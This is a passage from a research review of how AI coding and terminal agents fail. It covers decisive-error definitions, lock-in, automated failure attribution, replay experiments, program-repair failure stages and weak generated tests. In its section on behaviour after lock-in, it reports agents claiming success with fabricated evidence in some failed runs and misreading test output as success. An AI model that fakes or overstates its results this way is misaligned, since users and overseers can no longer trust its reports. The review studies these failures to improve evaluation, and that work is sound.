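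Most failures are harder to trace to a single step. Agents make several mistakes in a run and correct some of them, and a wrong idea can go many steps before it causes a problem. In the scikit-learn run described earlier, an analyst could reasonably blame GPT-5's ineffective `sed` command, its failure to check the file, or its decision to abandon a correct idea.

### Three definitions of the decisive error

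Researchers often call the step they are looking for the *decisive error*, but they don't all define it the same way.

One way to define the step at which a run went wrong is as the first departure from a correct path. Jiang and colleagues looked for this step in their failed runs. Finding it requires knowing what a correct path looks like, usually from the reference patch and the surrounding code. The step can be hard to identify because a task can have several correct paths, and opening the wrong file isn't a mistake if the agent soon moves on.

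Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, automated a strict version of this for customer-service agents, which change records in a database. They searched each failed run for the earliest change after which the benchmark's list of correct actions could no longer produce the right final database. Only 66 of 596 failed runs (11.1%) contained such a change. In the rest, the agent stopped while those actions could still have produced the right result. The share would probably be lower for coding agents, which can undo most of their edits.

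*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The original run doesn't show what would have happened after the correction, so annotators must either imagine it or replay the run with the error corrected.

Their formal definition assumes that correcting a step also makes every later step correct. Correcting the first mistake in a run would then always lead to success, so the first mistake always counts as the decisive one, even if the agent later fixed it without help. If the same agent instead continues on its own after the correction, it may succeed on some attempts and fail on others, so whether the mistake was decisive no longer has a yes-or-no answer.

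Zhao and colleagues define the decisive error as the one that determined the failure, as judged by someone who has read the whole run. It needn't be the first error. This definition sensibly ignores mistakes that the agent corrected, and applying it requires only the trajectory, its outcome and a careful reader. But a reader who knows how the run ended may overestimate how much an early step contributed to the failure.

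*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives an example where the choice of step matters. An agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Step 5 is the earliest departure, but correcting either step could save the run, and an annotator working in hindsight could defend choosing either.

### From the first error to the first visible sign

Zhao and colleagues marked three points in each of their 1,184 failed Terminal-Bench runs, which had a median length of 27 steps.

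| Point in the run | Meaning | Median step |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | The error that determined the failure | 7 |
| Lock-in | The point after which no recovery followed | about 12 |
| First visible sign | The first output that shows something is wrong | about 16 |

The medians for the decisive error and lock-in are five steps apart, but the median time between the two within a run is one step. These figures are consistent because the difference between two medians can differ greatly from the median difference. Suppose three runs make their decisive errors at steps 3, 7 and 12, and lock in at steps 12, 8 and 13, respectively. The median error is at step 7 and the median lock-in is at step 12, but the agents had 9, 1 and 1 steps to recover, so the median time to recover is one step.

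The real data are similarly lopsided. In 39% of the failed runs, lock-in came at the same step as the decisive error. In 44%, the agent had at least three steps to recover, and in 239 runs (20%), more than ten. An agent that checks its work every few steps would therefore be too late for many of these errors but in time for a fair number.

The median for the first visible sign covers only runs that had one. In 28% of the failed runs, no sign ever appeared.

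In one run with GPT-5, a failure at step 2 stayed hidden until step 23. The agent planned to build a website inside a git repository and commit it. At step 2, it ran a command to find the repository and `cd` into it. The directory change failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. Zhao and colleagues attribute more failures to unchecked assumptions like this one than to any other cause. The annotators put the lock-in at step 6, when the agent was setting up a branch and about to build the site in the wrong directory. It wrote every page there without seeing an error. When it tried to stage the files at step 23, git reported that the directory was not a git repository.

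Oddly, the published log shows no output for the branch commands that the agent ran at step 6, although Git normally prints the same message for them. If the terminal tool lost the message, the scaffold is partly responsible for the missing output.

The run may also have been recoverable at step 6, or even at step 23, when the agent could presumably have moved the pages. Zhao and colleagues call a run "unrecoverable" after lock-in, but they specify that this means only that nobody saw the run recover. A second attempt from the same step might have recovered. Their annotators agreed closely on where the three points fell (weighted kappas of at least 0.94), but weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement, and both annotators had started from the same draft by Claude.

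Spotting lock-in while a run is still going is much harder. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the opening part of each run, without the outcome, and asked whether the run had already locked in. Across 2,659 openings from 600 runs, its yes answers were right 82% of the time, but it detected only 18% of the locked-in cases when given just the task's name. Adding the task's main requirements raised this to 29%. The improvement was largest for ignored requirements, from 3% to 22%, because the model can't tell that a run has ignored a requirement without knowing the requirement. The model still flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in.

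### What agents do after lock-in

Only 18% of failed runs stopped soon after lock-in, while the other 82% continued without making progress. The lack of progress partly follows from the definition of lock-in, so it is more useful to know what the agents did and how long they kept going.

| Main activity after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
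| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents that misdiagnosed a problem wasted the most steps. They detected that something was wrong but kept trying plausible fixes for a cause that didn't exist.

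Agents fabricated success at some point in 26% of the failed runs, though this was the main activity in only 15%. In 84% of cases the fabrication began at or after lock-in, and the median starting point was the lock-in step itself. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabrication results from failure rather than causing it. That seems likely, but an agent that starts faking results has stopped looking for a fix, so annotators may have placed lock-in at the step where the faking began.

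Of the successful runs, 71% recovered from at least one error. Those recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed recovery attempts.

Zhao and colleagues also report that 92% of successful runs responded to an error signal before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% of failed runs. They take this to mean that recovery depends on acting on the evidence. I'd be cautious about this comparison because many of the failed runs showed their first error signal only when recovery was already impossible, so the agent could not have responded in time.

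### How well automatic methods find the step

Finding the decisive error by hand takes a long time, so researchers have tried to automate the task, which is called *failure attribution*. Zhang and colleagues built the first widely used test, Who&When, from 184 failure logs of systems in which several agents cooperate. The tasks are general questions that often require web browsing, not programming. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the logs and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels.

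Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read each log all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly picking the half more likely to contain the error. The best method for each task named the responsible agent correctly 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time. The step figure averages the results for automatically generated systems, whose logs have at most ten steps, and for one hand-built system with much longer logs. Picking steps at random would average 11.6%, so reading the logs improved accuracy by less than three percentage points. On the longest logs, step accuracy was close to zero for all three methods.

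Coding agents produce long logs too, full of file listings and source code. Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) collected 102 failed coding runs, averaging 52 steps each, in *TrajAudit*. Two annotators independently marked the earliest decisive error in each run, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.78. Under their guidelines, a step counts as an error only once the agent has settled on a wrong direction, so exploring several ideas does not count.

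The TrajAudit tool first has a model use the failed test to guess which part of the run went wrong. It then hides most of the tool output, keeping only patches and text that suggests an error, and an investigating agent opens hidden parts as needed. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, TrajAudit found the exact step in 52.0% of runs and came within three steps in 65.7%. The best of five earlier methods found the exact step in 30.4%. TrajAudit's accuracy fell to 34.3% without the initial guess and to 38.2% without the hiding.

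The tool is least accurate when the error comes early in a run. Accuracy was 19% to 26%, depending on the model, for errors in the first fifth of the steps, compared with 54% to 57% for errors near the middle. When the tool was wrong, it chose too late a step 81% of the time, and the average delay was 14.5 steps. An early misunderstanding leaves little trace until the agent acts on it, so the tool tends to pick the step where the agent acts. If decisive errors usually come as early as Zhao and colleagues found, this is a serious weakness.

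The 102 runs are also easier to label than most. Wang and colleagues started with 500 and had 364 left after removing unclear tasks and unfair tests. They then kept only the runs with exactly one failing test, because several failing tests might point to several separate errors. This excludes many of the runs where it is most doubtful that a single step was decisive.

A high score may also reflect the labels more than the method. In the data that Naagarajan and Streif tested, a rule that always picked the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. When an agent had given up, the labels put the error at the point where it gave up, which is usually the end of the run. On failures where replay could confirm a decisive step, the rule did little better than chance.

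Planting errors in logs can create similar shortcuts. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in ALFAgent, a set of logs with planted errors, choosing the last step that contained any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. New methods should therefore have to beat the best rule that can be applied without reading the log.

### Replaying a run from the suspected step

All of these scores measure agreement with someone's label. A stronger test is to restore the files and conversation to their state just before the suspected step, replace that step with a better one, and let the same agent continue.

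Wang and colleagues resumed 30 of their 102 runs with a corrected plan, diagnosis or edit, which annotators wrote without looking at the reference patch. All 30 succeeded. Luck can't explain that result, so it is good evidence that the corrections were enough to save the runs. It is weaker evidence that the annotators found the earliest step at which a correction was needed, because a corrected diagnosis also gives the agent information it never had, and the same hint might have worked just as well ten steps later.

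Agents also sometimes succeed on a second try without help, so a replay with a correction needs a control. Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's original action five times at the same step and subtracted that success rate from the rate with the correction. Their tasks involved refunds and stock records instead of code. They had kept only failures that the agent rarely recovered from when restarted from an early point, yet 27.7% of replays from a randomly chosen step still succeeded without a correction. At that rate, one success after a correction is weak evidence that the correction helped, while five out of five would happen by luck about once in 600 times. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, chose steps and corrections that raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points.

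*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* describes a way to find the step without relying on anyone's suspicion. The researchers restarted failed SWE-bench Verified runs from many different steps, changed nothing, and counted how often the agent went on to succeed. If V(t) is the chance of success after step t, the damage done at that step is

drop at step t = V(t − 1) − V(t)

In a failed run, the chance of success starts at the agent's normal pass rate for the task and ends at zero. If the agent normally solves the task 60% of the time, plotting the chance at each step shows where the run lost those 60 percentage points.

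In one run on the task matplotlib-25960, the agent made a harmless-looking file search at step 6 and turned to the wrong class. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from before that step and in none of 32 from after it. A single drop accounted for at least half of the lost chance of success in only 17 of the 47 runs. In the other 30, the chance fell gradually over several steps, so it probably doesn't make sense to look for a single decisive error in those runs.

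The largest drop came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. This fits well with Zhao and colleagues' finding, even though the agents, tasks and methods differed.

The researchers also asked four judge models to mark the first mistake in each run. At 66% of the marked steps, the measured chance of success didn't drop, and only 7 of 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. The judges included two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which both also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. They may have been right, since many successful runs contain errors, but a mistake is a poor explanation for a failure if an agent can make it and still succeed.

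The 66% figure somewhat understates the judges' accuracy. Most of the marked steps had only 16 restarts before and 16 after, so a step that cut the chance of success from 30% to 20% would show no drop about a third of the time. The 7 out of 188 figure understates their accuracy even more. When the researchers simulated their own procedure on the measured curves, it found the right step only 28% of the time. Both results are still evidence against treating a judge's label as the cause of a failure.

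Replay has other limits. Each curve took an average of 331 restarts, so analyzing one failed run per issue in a sample the size of Liu and colleagues' 150 would take about 50,000. About a quarter of the runs couldn't be reproduced exactly, because their commands printed values that changed each time. The method also can't find where a run went wrong on tasks the agent always fails, because the chance of success is zero from the start. Only 21 of the 150 tasks had the mixture of passes and failures that the researchers wanted.

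Replaying the recorded actions takes less compute than having the agent generate new ones. The optimiser in *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) removes steps from a failed coding run and keeps the few that still produce the same error, which cut the median run from 129 steps to 8. It can also remove or replace one suspected step and replay the rest. This is a useful check on a diagnosis made only by reading the log. When the researchers planted a faulty step, a model that read the log identified that step or one next to it only 57.3% of the time. But because the later actions are fixed, the replay can't show whether the agent would have noticed the problem and changed course.

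## What failure analyses show about program repair

When recent agents fail on SWE-bench Verified, they have usually found the right part of the code but written a wrong or incomplete fix. On larger codebases and in less common languages, they still often look in the wrong place.

Success depends heavily on the task. Liu and colleagues found that three tools running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet each solved 55% to 58% of the issues that developers had fixed in a single file. When the developers' fix covered several files, OpenHands solved 25.3%, Agentless 18.3% and Tools + Claude 11.3%. The tools did best on the shortest issue descriptions, worse as descriptions approached 500 tokens, and better again on the longest ones, which often include error logs, code and explicit steps. The 12 unsolved tasks in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data show that a small fix isn't always easy.

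### Two very different distributions

Liu and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both sorted failures on SWE-bench Verified by stage.

| | Liu and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 |
| Scaffolds | Agentless, OpenHands, Tools + Claude | mini-SWE-agent |
| Labels per failure | One or more | One, for the earliest breakdown |
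| Understanding the issue | No separate stage | 29% |
| Finding the code | 51.3% (Agentless) | 7% |
| Choosing a fix | Part of a wider repair stage | 37% |
| Implementing it | Part of the same repair stage | 2% |
| Testing and revising | 49.1% (OpenHands), 51.7% (Tools + Claude) | No separate stage |
| Validation and test harness | No separate stage | 25% |

Part of the gap in localization failures comes from the labelling rules, so the gap alone does not show that agents have learned to find the code. If a misleading suggestion sends an agent to the wrong file, Liu and colleagues call it a localization failure, while Jiang and colleagues classify it as a failure to understand the issue. Jiang and colleagues attribute 27 failures to misleading hints. Counting all 27 as localization failures would raise that category's share in their study from 7% to 18%.

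The single label also leaves out later errors, so the table doesn't show that newer models have stopped looping or misreading test results. GPT-5 wrote almost twice as much in its failed runs as in its successful ones, about 15,800 tokens compared with 8,200. Jiang and colleagues interpret the extra output as unproductive debugging.

The scaffold also matters, since Agentless can't search again after choosing where to edit. With the same model, OpenHands and Tools + Claude had localization errors in 41% and 39% of their failures on easy tasks, and generally in a smaller share on harder ones. Letting the agent explore seems to help, but the share stays far above 7%.

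Isolating the effect of the model requires keeping the scaffold and the labelling rule the same. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared seven models using one automatic rule that checks how many of the files and functions in the reference patch an agent opened, read and edited. In SWE-agent's failures on SWE-bench Verified, the small model Qwen3-8B opened fewer than half of the relevant files 41.1% of the time, compared with 6.7% for GPT-5. The models that Jiang and colleagues tested are therefore probably better at finding code than Claude 3.5 Sonnet was, but the drop from 51% to 7% exaggerates the improvement.

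### Understanding the issue

Jiang and colleagues attributed 44 of the 71 failures at this stage to misreading the task or lacking specialist knowledge, and 27 to following a misleading hint. Their main example of a misleading hint is scikit-learn-26194, an issue about ROC curves, which show how a classifier's hits and false alarms change as its cut-off moves. The function that calculates the curve adds an extra cut-off above the highest score so that the curve starts at (0, 0). A user complained that this cut-off could exceed 1 even when the scores were probabilities, and suggested clipping it. Gemini 3 Pro followed the suggestion, but the developers set the extra cut-off to infinity.

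Jiang and colleagues argue that clipping stops the curve from reliably starting at (0, 0). The patch they print doesn't have this problem, because it uses 1 only if 1 is above the highest score and otherwise adds 1 to the highest score as before. It leaves part of the complaint unresolved, since a highest score of exactly 1 still produces a cut-off of 2. The hidden tests probably expect a cut-off of infinity, but infinity is also above 1, and the suggestion in the issue wouldn't lead anyone to it. If the tests do expect infinity, this failure may belong with the faulty evaluations.

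Liu and colleagues describe a clearer case, sympy-15599, in which the issue included a suggested change to how the library simplifies remainders. The agent made that change, which fixed the reported expression, `Mod(3*i, 2)`, but broke others.

Agents can also miss requirements that the issue only implies. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares each run with a checked list of clarifications and a reference plan. For most combinations of model and scaffold, missed requirements were the most common cause of failure, affecting 24.5% to 46.0% of all tasks.

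The mix of failures also changed with the scaffold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro resolved 40.5% of tasks in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, and 39.3% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Missed requirements made up about 44% of the model's failures in Codex and 67% in Claude Code. Someone who tested only one scaffold could easily have mistaken the resulting mix of failures for a property of the model.

### Finding the code

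The issue in django-16560 asks for a new parameter, `violation_error_code`, on every type of database constraint. The agents changed the base class and the subclasses in the main database module. They missed `ExclusionConstraint`, a subclass in a separate folder for PostgreSQL features, so their patches broke for anyone using it.

All three models made this mistake. If they made it on every attempt, this one task accounts for 9 of the 17 localization failures that Jiang and colleagues found. The failure is also fairly advanced, since the agents found the central code but missed code distantly related to it.

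*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) checked whether patches from three agents changed every file in the reference patch. On SWE-bench Verified, 59% to 67% of failed patches did, compared with 92% to 96% of successful ones. The paper's headline figure for failed patches, 72% to 81%, comes from SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench. Most failed runs still reached the right files, but choosing the wrong ones was a common error.

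The evidence about functions is harder to reconcile. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that only 28% to 32% of *successful* patches on SWE-bench Verified changed all the functions in the reference patch, and they conclude that a bug can often be fixed in several places. Kim and colleagues looked at 350 tasks that at least two models had solved, and found that the successful patches changed exactly the same functions in 93.7% of those tasks. The most likely explanation for the conflict is that the two studies extract function names from patches differently.

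Kim and colleagues also tested how much it helps an agent to know that it has found a correct file. They reran GPT-5 and sent it a confirmation whenever it opened a file that the reference patch changes. GPT-5 received the message on 490 of the 500 tasks, so it nearly always opened at least one correct file unaided. The confirmation raised its resolve rate from 66.0% to 70.6%, equivalent to preventing about one in seven failures. Most of GPT-5's failures therefore had a cause other than not knowing that a file it had opened was correct, although the message couldn't help with files that it never opened.

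Results from other benchmarks are less encouraging. On PolyBench Verified, which has 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript, GPT-5's failures in SWE-agent were distributed very differently.

| What GPT-5 did in its failed runs | SWE-bench Verified | PolyBench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Opened fewer than half of the right files | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| Opened the files but missed most of the right functions | 4.3% | 41.3% |
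| Saw the functions but mostly edited elsewhere | 20.9% | 8.7% |
| Edited the right functions, but the patch was wrong | 68.1% | 31.2% |

*BC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on a specialised language for business-management software. GitHub Copilot with Claude Opus 4.6, a strong model, failed 176 of 505 bug-fixing attempts. In 47.7% of those failures, it edited the wrong file or the wrong region of the right file. The benchmark measures location by overlap with the reference patch, so a few of these edits may have been in a reasonable place.

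*LoLBench* (2026), which covers changes to large software systems, gives each failed task one unit of blame and divides it among the stages. Averaged over 28 agents, finding the code received 30.9 units and editing it received 25.3. When the same four models were run in both Codex and Claude Code, finding the code received 11.8 to 16.2 more units in Codex. Some of that difference may only mean that Codex failed more tasks, since the units are counts and not percentages. Together, these results suggest that agents have mostly learned to find code in well-known Python projects, where the fixes are usually small, and that the skill doesn't carry over reliably to other settings.

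### Choosing a fix

In Jiang and colleagues' study, agents failed most often when choosing a fix, with 90 failures at that stage. GPT-5 had the most partial fixes (21), while Gemini 3 Pro had the most wrong strategies (13). Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed slightly more often at understanding issues (32.9% of its 70 failures) than at choosing fixes (31.4%), a difference of only one run.

One common mistake is to suppress a symptom. In django-16938, exporting certain linked records crashed. The export code requested only record IDs, but a custom setting made Django try to load related records too, and Django can't do both in one query. Liu and colleagues' example patch wraps the ID-only request in a `try` block and ignores any error. The correct fix removes the conflicting setting before making the request.

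Liu and colleagues say that the patch hides the conflict by skipping the ID-only request, but the patch as printed probably doesn't hide it. Django runs a query only when the program reads the results, and the patch reads them after the `try` block has ended, so the crash would still happen. An agent that had rerun the failing export should have noticed this.

Other fixes are much too large. In sphinx-11510, GPT-5 copied more than 100 lines from the Docutils library to add one event to the documentation tool Sphinx. The developers temporarily wrapped a single method instead. Jiang and colleagues rightly criticise the copied code as hard to maintain. But the tests don't measure maintainability, so the patch must have failed for another reason, which their account doesn't identify.

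Newer models still produce superficial repairs, though some do so much less than others. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) groups misguided exploration in one category with patches that treat the visible symptom without tracing the underlying scientific problem. On 119 shared tasks, this category accounts for 13 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 71 categorised failures but only 2 of Claude Opus 5's 58. The two models ran in different scaffolds, which may explain part of the difference.

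### Implementing the fix

Jiang and colleagues attribute only 4 of the 243 failures to implementation, including the scikit-learn-13135 run with the ineffective `sed` command. But they count only trouble with tools as implementation failure, while Liu and colleagues also count mistakes in coding a sound plan. In django-11141, for example, the agent removed a check that was too strict, and the program then misclassified empty directories.

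Agents can also write good code and then lose it. Kim and colleagues studied 914 failures in which, by their measure, SWE-agent had edited the right functions. They classify 39.7% of these as *coherence collapse*, in which the agent reaches the right code and then abandons or breaks its own progress. The category combines two patterns:

- In 97 runs, the agent made an edit that shared more than half of its tokens with the reference patch, and a later edit overwrote or corrupted it.
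- In 266 runs, the agent tried to edit the right file at least three times, and none of those edits survived into the final patch.

In five of the 97 runs, the agent wrote exactly the same patch as the human developers and then destroyed it. Kim and colleagues submitted these five patches to the test harness, and all passed. In another 25 runs, the agent came close to the reference patch.

The researchers conclude that agents should save a checkpoint whenever an edit passes the existing tests. This might help, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the researchers identified the five patches by comparing them with the reference patch, which an agent doesn't have. The existing tests are a poor substitute, since they usually pass on the faulty code too.

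The 266 runs are weaker evidence of collapse because the rule doesn't require any of the lost edits to have been correct. An agent that tried three bad fixes and dropped them all would qualify. Longer runs also contain more edits, which may be why coherence collapse rises from 21.7% of these failures in the shortest quarter of runs to 63.7% in the longest. The share of runs with an overwritten near-correct edit stays about the same at every length, so losing track in a long conversation probably isn't the only reason models overwrite these edits.

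About a fifth of the 914 runs don't fit the group's description, because the rule labels 161 as edits to the wrong function and 16 as having no edit. Kim and colleagues report that the five stronger models edited the right functions in 60% to 69% of their failures in SWE-agent and OpenHands. If the same labels apply to those models, that range is somewhat too high. Localization probably still isn't the main problem on SWE-bench Verified, because the error would have to be much larger to change that finding.

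### Checking the fix

An agent's own tests often cover too little. In sympy-12236, dividing polynomials gave a wrong answer. OpenHands reproduced the bug but wrongly attributed it to the handling of symbols, and kept adding code as new errors appeared. Its final patch produced the expected output in its own tests but failed the project's test for the `div` method. SWE-agent solved the same task with a simple safeguard that compares the simplified expression with the original and keeps the original number type if the two don't match.

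Majgaonkar and colleagues take this as a sign that defensive programming can make up for limited mathematical knowledge. It did in this run, but SWE-agent was using Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenHands an older Sonnet model, so SWE-agent may have found the better approach because it had the better model.

Liu and colleagues found several ways agents go wrong when checking their fixes. They leave out the database or configuration that a test needs, or check that a Matplotlib plot appears without checking what it shows. The most common checking error in OpenHands' failures was misreading the output, with the agent declaring success when a test still failed or the result hadn't changed.

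Errors in testing and revising become more common as tasks get harder. They occurred in 27% of OpenHands' failures on easy tasks and 64% of its failures on the few hard tasks in the sample. A competent first attempt is often enough for an easy task, but a hard one usually takes several attempts, each of which depends on reading the last result correctly.

### Reasoning, knowledge and environment

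Liu and colleagues also recorded why each failure happened, as did Zhao and colleagues in their study of terminal tasks. The two studies' results look very similar.

| Liu and colleagues: issue resolution | Share | Zhao and colleagues: terminal tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed reasoning | about 65% | Misused information | 57.9% |
| Missing knowledge | about 25% | Missing knowledge or skill | 32.8% |
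| Trouble interacting with the environment | about 10% | Obstacles outside the agent's control | 9.4% |

But categories in the same row differ in which failures they cover. Suppose an agent changes a function without reading the code that calls it. Liu and colleagues would count this as a lack of knowledge, a category that includes missing context from the codebase. Zhao and colleagues would count it as misused information, because the agent could have read that code. The two schemes would also put a mistyped command in different rows. It fits Liu and colleagues' environment category, which includes errors in using tools, but not Zhao and colleagues', which covers only obstacles that the agent didn't create.

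One of Zhao and colleagues' examples shows how hard it can be to classify a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder. It used `sudo`, which runs a command as administrator, and got an error saying that `sudo` was not installed. Gemini concluded that it lacked permission and eventually built the folder in the wrong place. But the first part of its second command had created the folder without `sudo`, and only the rest of that command had failed. Zhao and colleagues call this a false premise, which is a misuse of information. Another annotator could reasonably call it a gap in knowledge about Linux, or trouble with the environment.

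The similarity could also be a coincidence. Across the 21 combinations of model and scaffold in Zhao and colleagues' study, the share of failures from misused information ranged from 44% to 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4 alone, it was 57% in OpenHands and 80% in Terminus2. With so much variation within one study, the closeness of the two studies' averages, which are seven points apart, isn't very informative.

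Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, took a more direct approach by checking agents' factual claims about the task. They ran four open-weight models on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks and used a language model to extract the claims from the written reasoning. An agent with access to the original code and documentation then checked each claim. In one run, the model's reasoning stated that the code already handled every numbered email field, but it handled only the first two. The patch was wrong, even though the run showed none of the usual warning signs, such as repeated actions.

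The average run contained 191 checkable claims, and at least 9.6% of all claims were false. False claims appeared in 96.7% of the successful runs, so finding one does little to predict whether a run will fail. Most were harmless, either because the agent corrected itself or because the patch didn't depend on them.

Wang and colleagues then worked backwards from the defects in the 188 incorrect patches and traced 127 patches to false claims. When they replayed a run and corrected such a claim just before submission, the agent fixed the linked defect 89.0% of the time. This is good evidence that the false claim mattered, although a correction also shows the agent where to look. Only 11.5% of the corrections made the whole task pass, mainly because the patches had other defects. Many failed patches evidently have more than one defect, which makes it harder to justify assigning each failure a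 single cause.

Agents were wrong about the requirements in 5.5% of their claims, about the existing code in 13.5%, and about whether a proposed fix would work in 14.7%. The low rate for requirements is compatible with the finding that missed requirements are the most common problem, because an agent that overlooks a requirement makes no claim about it that could be counted as false.

### How failures change with newer models

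Newer models solve many of the tasks that older ones failed. Of Wang and colleagues' 100 tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 43 and its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, solved 64. Qwen3.6-27B solved 44 and Qwen3.8-27B solved 61. The newer models also made about twice as many checkable claims.

A smaller comparison suggests the opposite, but its result is hard to believe. Liu and colleagues report that OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet solved only 7 of the 108 sampled issues that it had failed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SWE-agent solved 333 of the 500 tasks with Claude 4 Sonnet, 68 more than OpenHands had solved with the older model. If OpenHands had improved about as much, it should have solved about 30 of the 108.

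The way models work has also changed between versions, though not always in the same way. In the same generic scaffold, Badertdinov and Golubev found that the average number of actions per run fell from 24.4 with GPT-5.4 to 12.8 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 both took about 47 actions, but Opus 5 was far more likely to read selected lines of a file. These figures include both successful and failed runs.

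In the most recent studies, agents fail on details and on connections between parts of a program. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), GPT-6 Astra failed 17 of 61 tasks. Its problems included new code not properly connected to the program's public interface, inputs in the wrong format, and inconsistent handling of shared data between parts of a program. GLM 5.3 often wrote broadly relevant code but got the order of results, the wording of errors or the boundary cases wrong, even after feedback. GPT-5.6 Sol ran tests, but sometimes on the wrong path through the program.

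The same benchmark also shows that models with equal scores can fail on different tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and three other models each solved 43 tasks, but together they solved 51, so each failed 8 tasks that at least one of the others solved.

Agents have more trouble when they have to keep building on their own work. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of individual steps but completed only 18.5% of whole tasks. Given four attempts, it completed 31.9% of the tasks at least once, so it fails some tasks only some of the time. Agents did best at making programs faster, where Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 45.8% of the time. They did worst on upgrade tasks, which require building a system and then changing its behaviour release by release. No model succeeded on more than 8.8% of attempts at these tasks, and 16 of the 20 were not solved by any model.

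## What failure analyses show about test generation

Analysts can find most wrong patches among the failed runs, because those patches fail the hidden tests. A weak test can run and pass while checking almost nothing, so it never appears there, and neither does a defective patch that passes. To find weak tests, researchers have to run them on code they know is faulty.

### How to tell whether a test checks anything

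The *test oracle* is the part of a test that checks whether the program behaved correctly. It is usually an assertion, a line that makes the test fail if some condition is false. A test without an oracle can fail only if something crashes while it runs.

In SWT-Bench, a *bug-reproducing test* must fail before a reported bug is fixed and pass afterward. For the `floatformat` bug, such a test could check all 20 decimal places of the number in the bug report. A test that checked only the first two would pass both before and after the fix, so it wouldn't reproduce the bug.

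Developers write many tests without a particular bug in mind, and researchers judge these tests with *mutation testing*. They make many copies of the program, plant one small fault in each, and run the tests on every copy. Each faulty copy is a *mutant*, and a test *kills* a mutant by failing on it.

Suppose the function `is_adult(age)` returns `age >= 18`. This table shows how four tests would do on three mutants.

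| Test | Mutant: `age > 18` | Mutant: always false | Mutant: always true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls `is_adult(30)` and checks nothing | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Asserts that `is_adult(30)` is true | Missed | Killed | Missed |
| Asserts that `is_adult(18)` is true | Killed | Killed | Missed |
| Asserts that `is_adult(17)` is false | Missed | Missed | Killed |

All four tests pass on the correct function and run every line of it, so neither pass rate nor code coverage would distinguish the first test from the others.

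### Tests that don't reproduce the bug

*A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 failing tests from two tools, the general-purpose agent OpenHands and AssertFlip, each running on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. AssertFlip follows a more fixed routine than OpenHands. It has the model write a test that passes on the faulty code, inverts the assertion so that the test should fail there, and then has a model review the result.

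| Class | Failing tests | Share | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical failure | 258 | 59% | Environment errors (120), wrong use of a library (101) |
| Misimplementation | 158 | 36% | Faulty logic (65), wrong assertion (58), wrong input or mock (35) |
| Requirement misunderstanding | 19 | 4% | Missed edge case (13), misread description (6) |

(The paper gives percentages of all 994 generated tests instead, and puts the first two classes together at 30.0%. Its own counts give 41.9%.)

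The order of the top two classes depends on which class wrong library calls belong to. In django-13807, Django crashes when it loads data into a table whose name is an SQL keyword. The generated test never created the table, so it crashed for an unrelated reason. Filippelli and colleagues count this as a wrong library call, which makes it a mechanical failure. But they describe misimplementation as an improper test state, and a missing table seems to fit that description. Moving all 101 wrong library calls to misimplementation would lower mechanical failures to 36% and raise misimplementations to 60%.

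Some of the environment errors may not be the agent's fault. In the paper's example, astropy-7166, the test runner rejected the option `--no-header`. A test file doesn't normally set the runner's options, so the harness may have caused that failure.

The choice of tool and model changed the results a great deal.

| Tool and model | Tests delivered | Failed | Valid | Mechanical share of failures |
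|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssertFlip, GPT-4o-mini | 71 | 28 (39%) | 43 | 36% |
| AssertFlip, GPT-5-mini | 263 | 45 (17%) | 218 | 44% |
| OpenHands, GPT-4o-mini | 196 | 180 (92%) | 16 | 71% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5-mini | 464 | 182 (39%) | 282 | 55% |

AssertFlip has the lower failure rate with both models, probably because its routine shows early whether a test runs. It also delivers far fewer tests, and the taxonomy excludes tasks for which it delivers none. OpenHands produced more valid tests with GPT-5-mini, despite failing more than twice as often, but AssertFlip produced more with GPT-4o-mini. Which tool is better therefore depends on the model and on whether a missing test counts as a failure.

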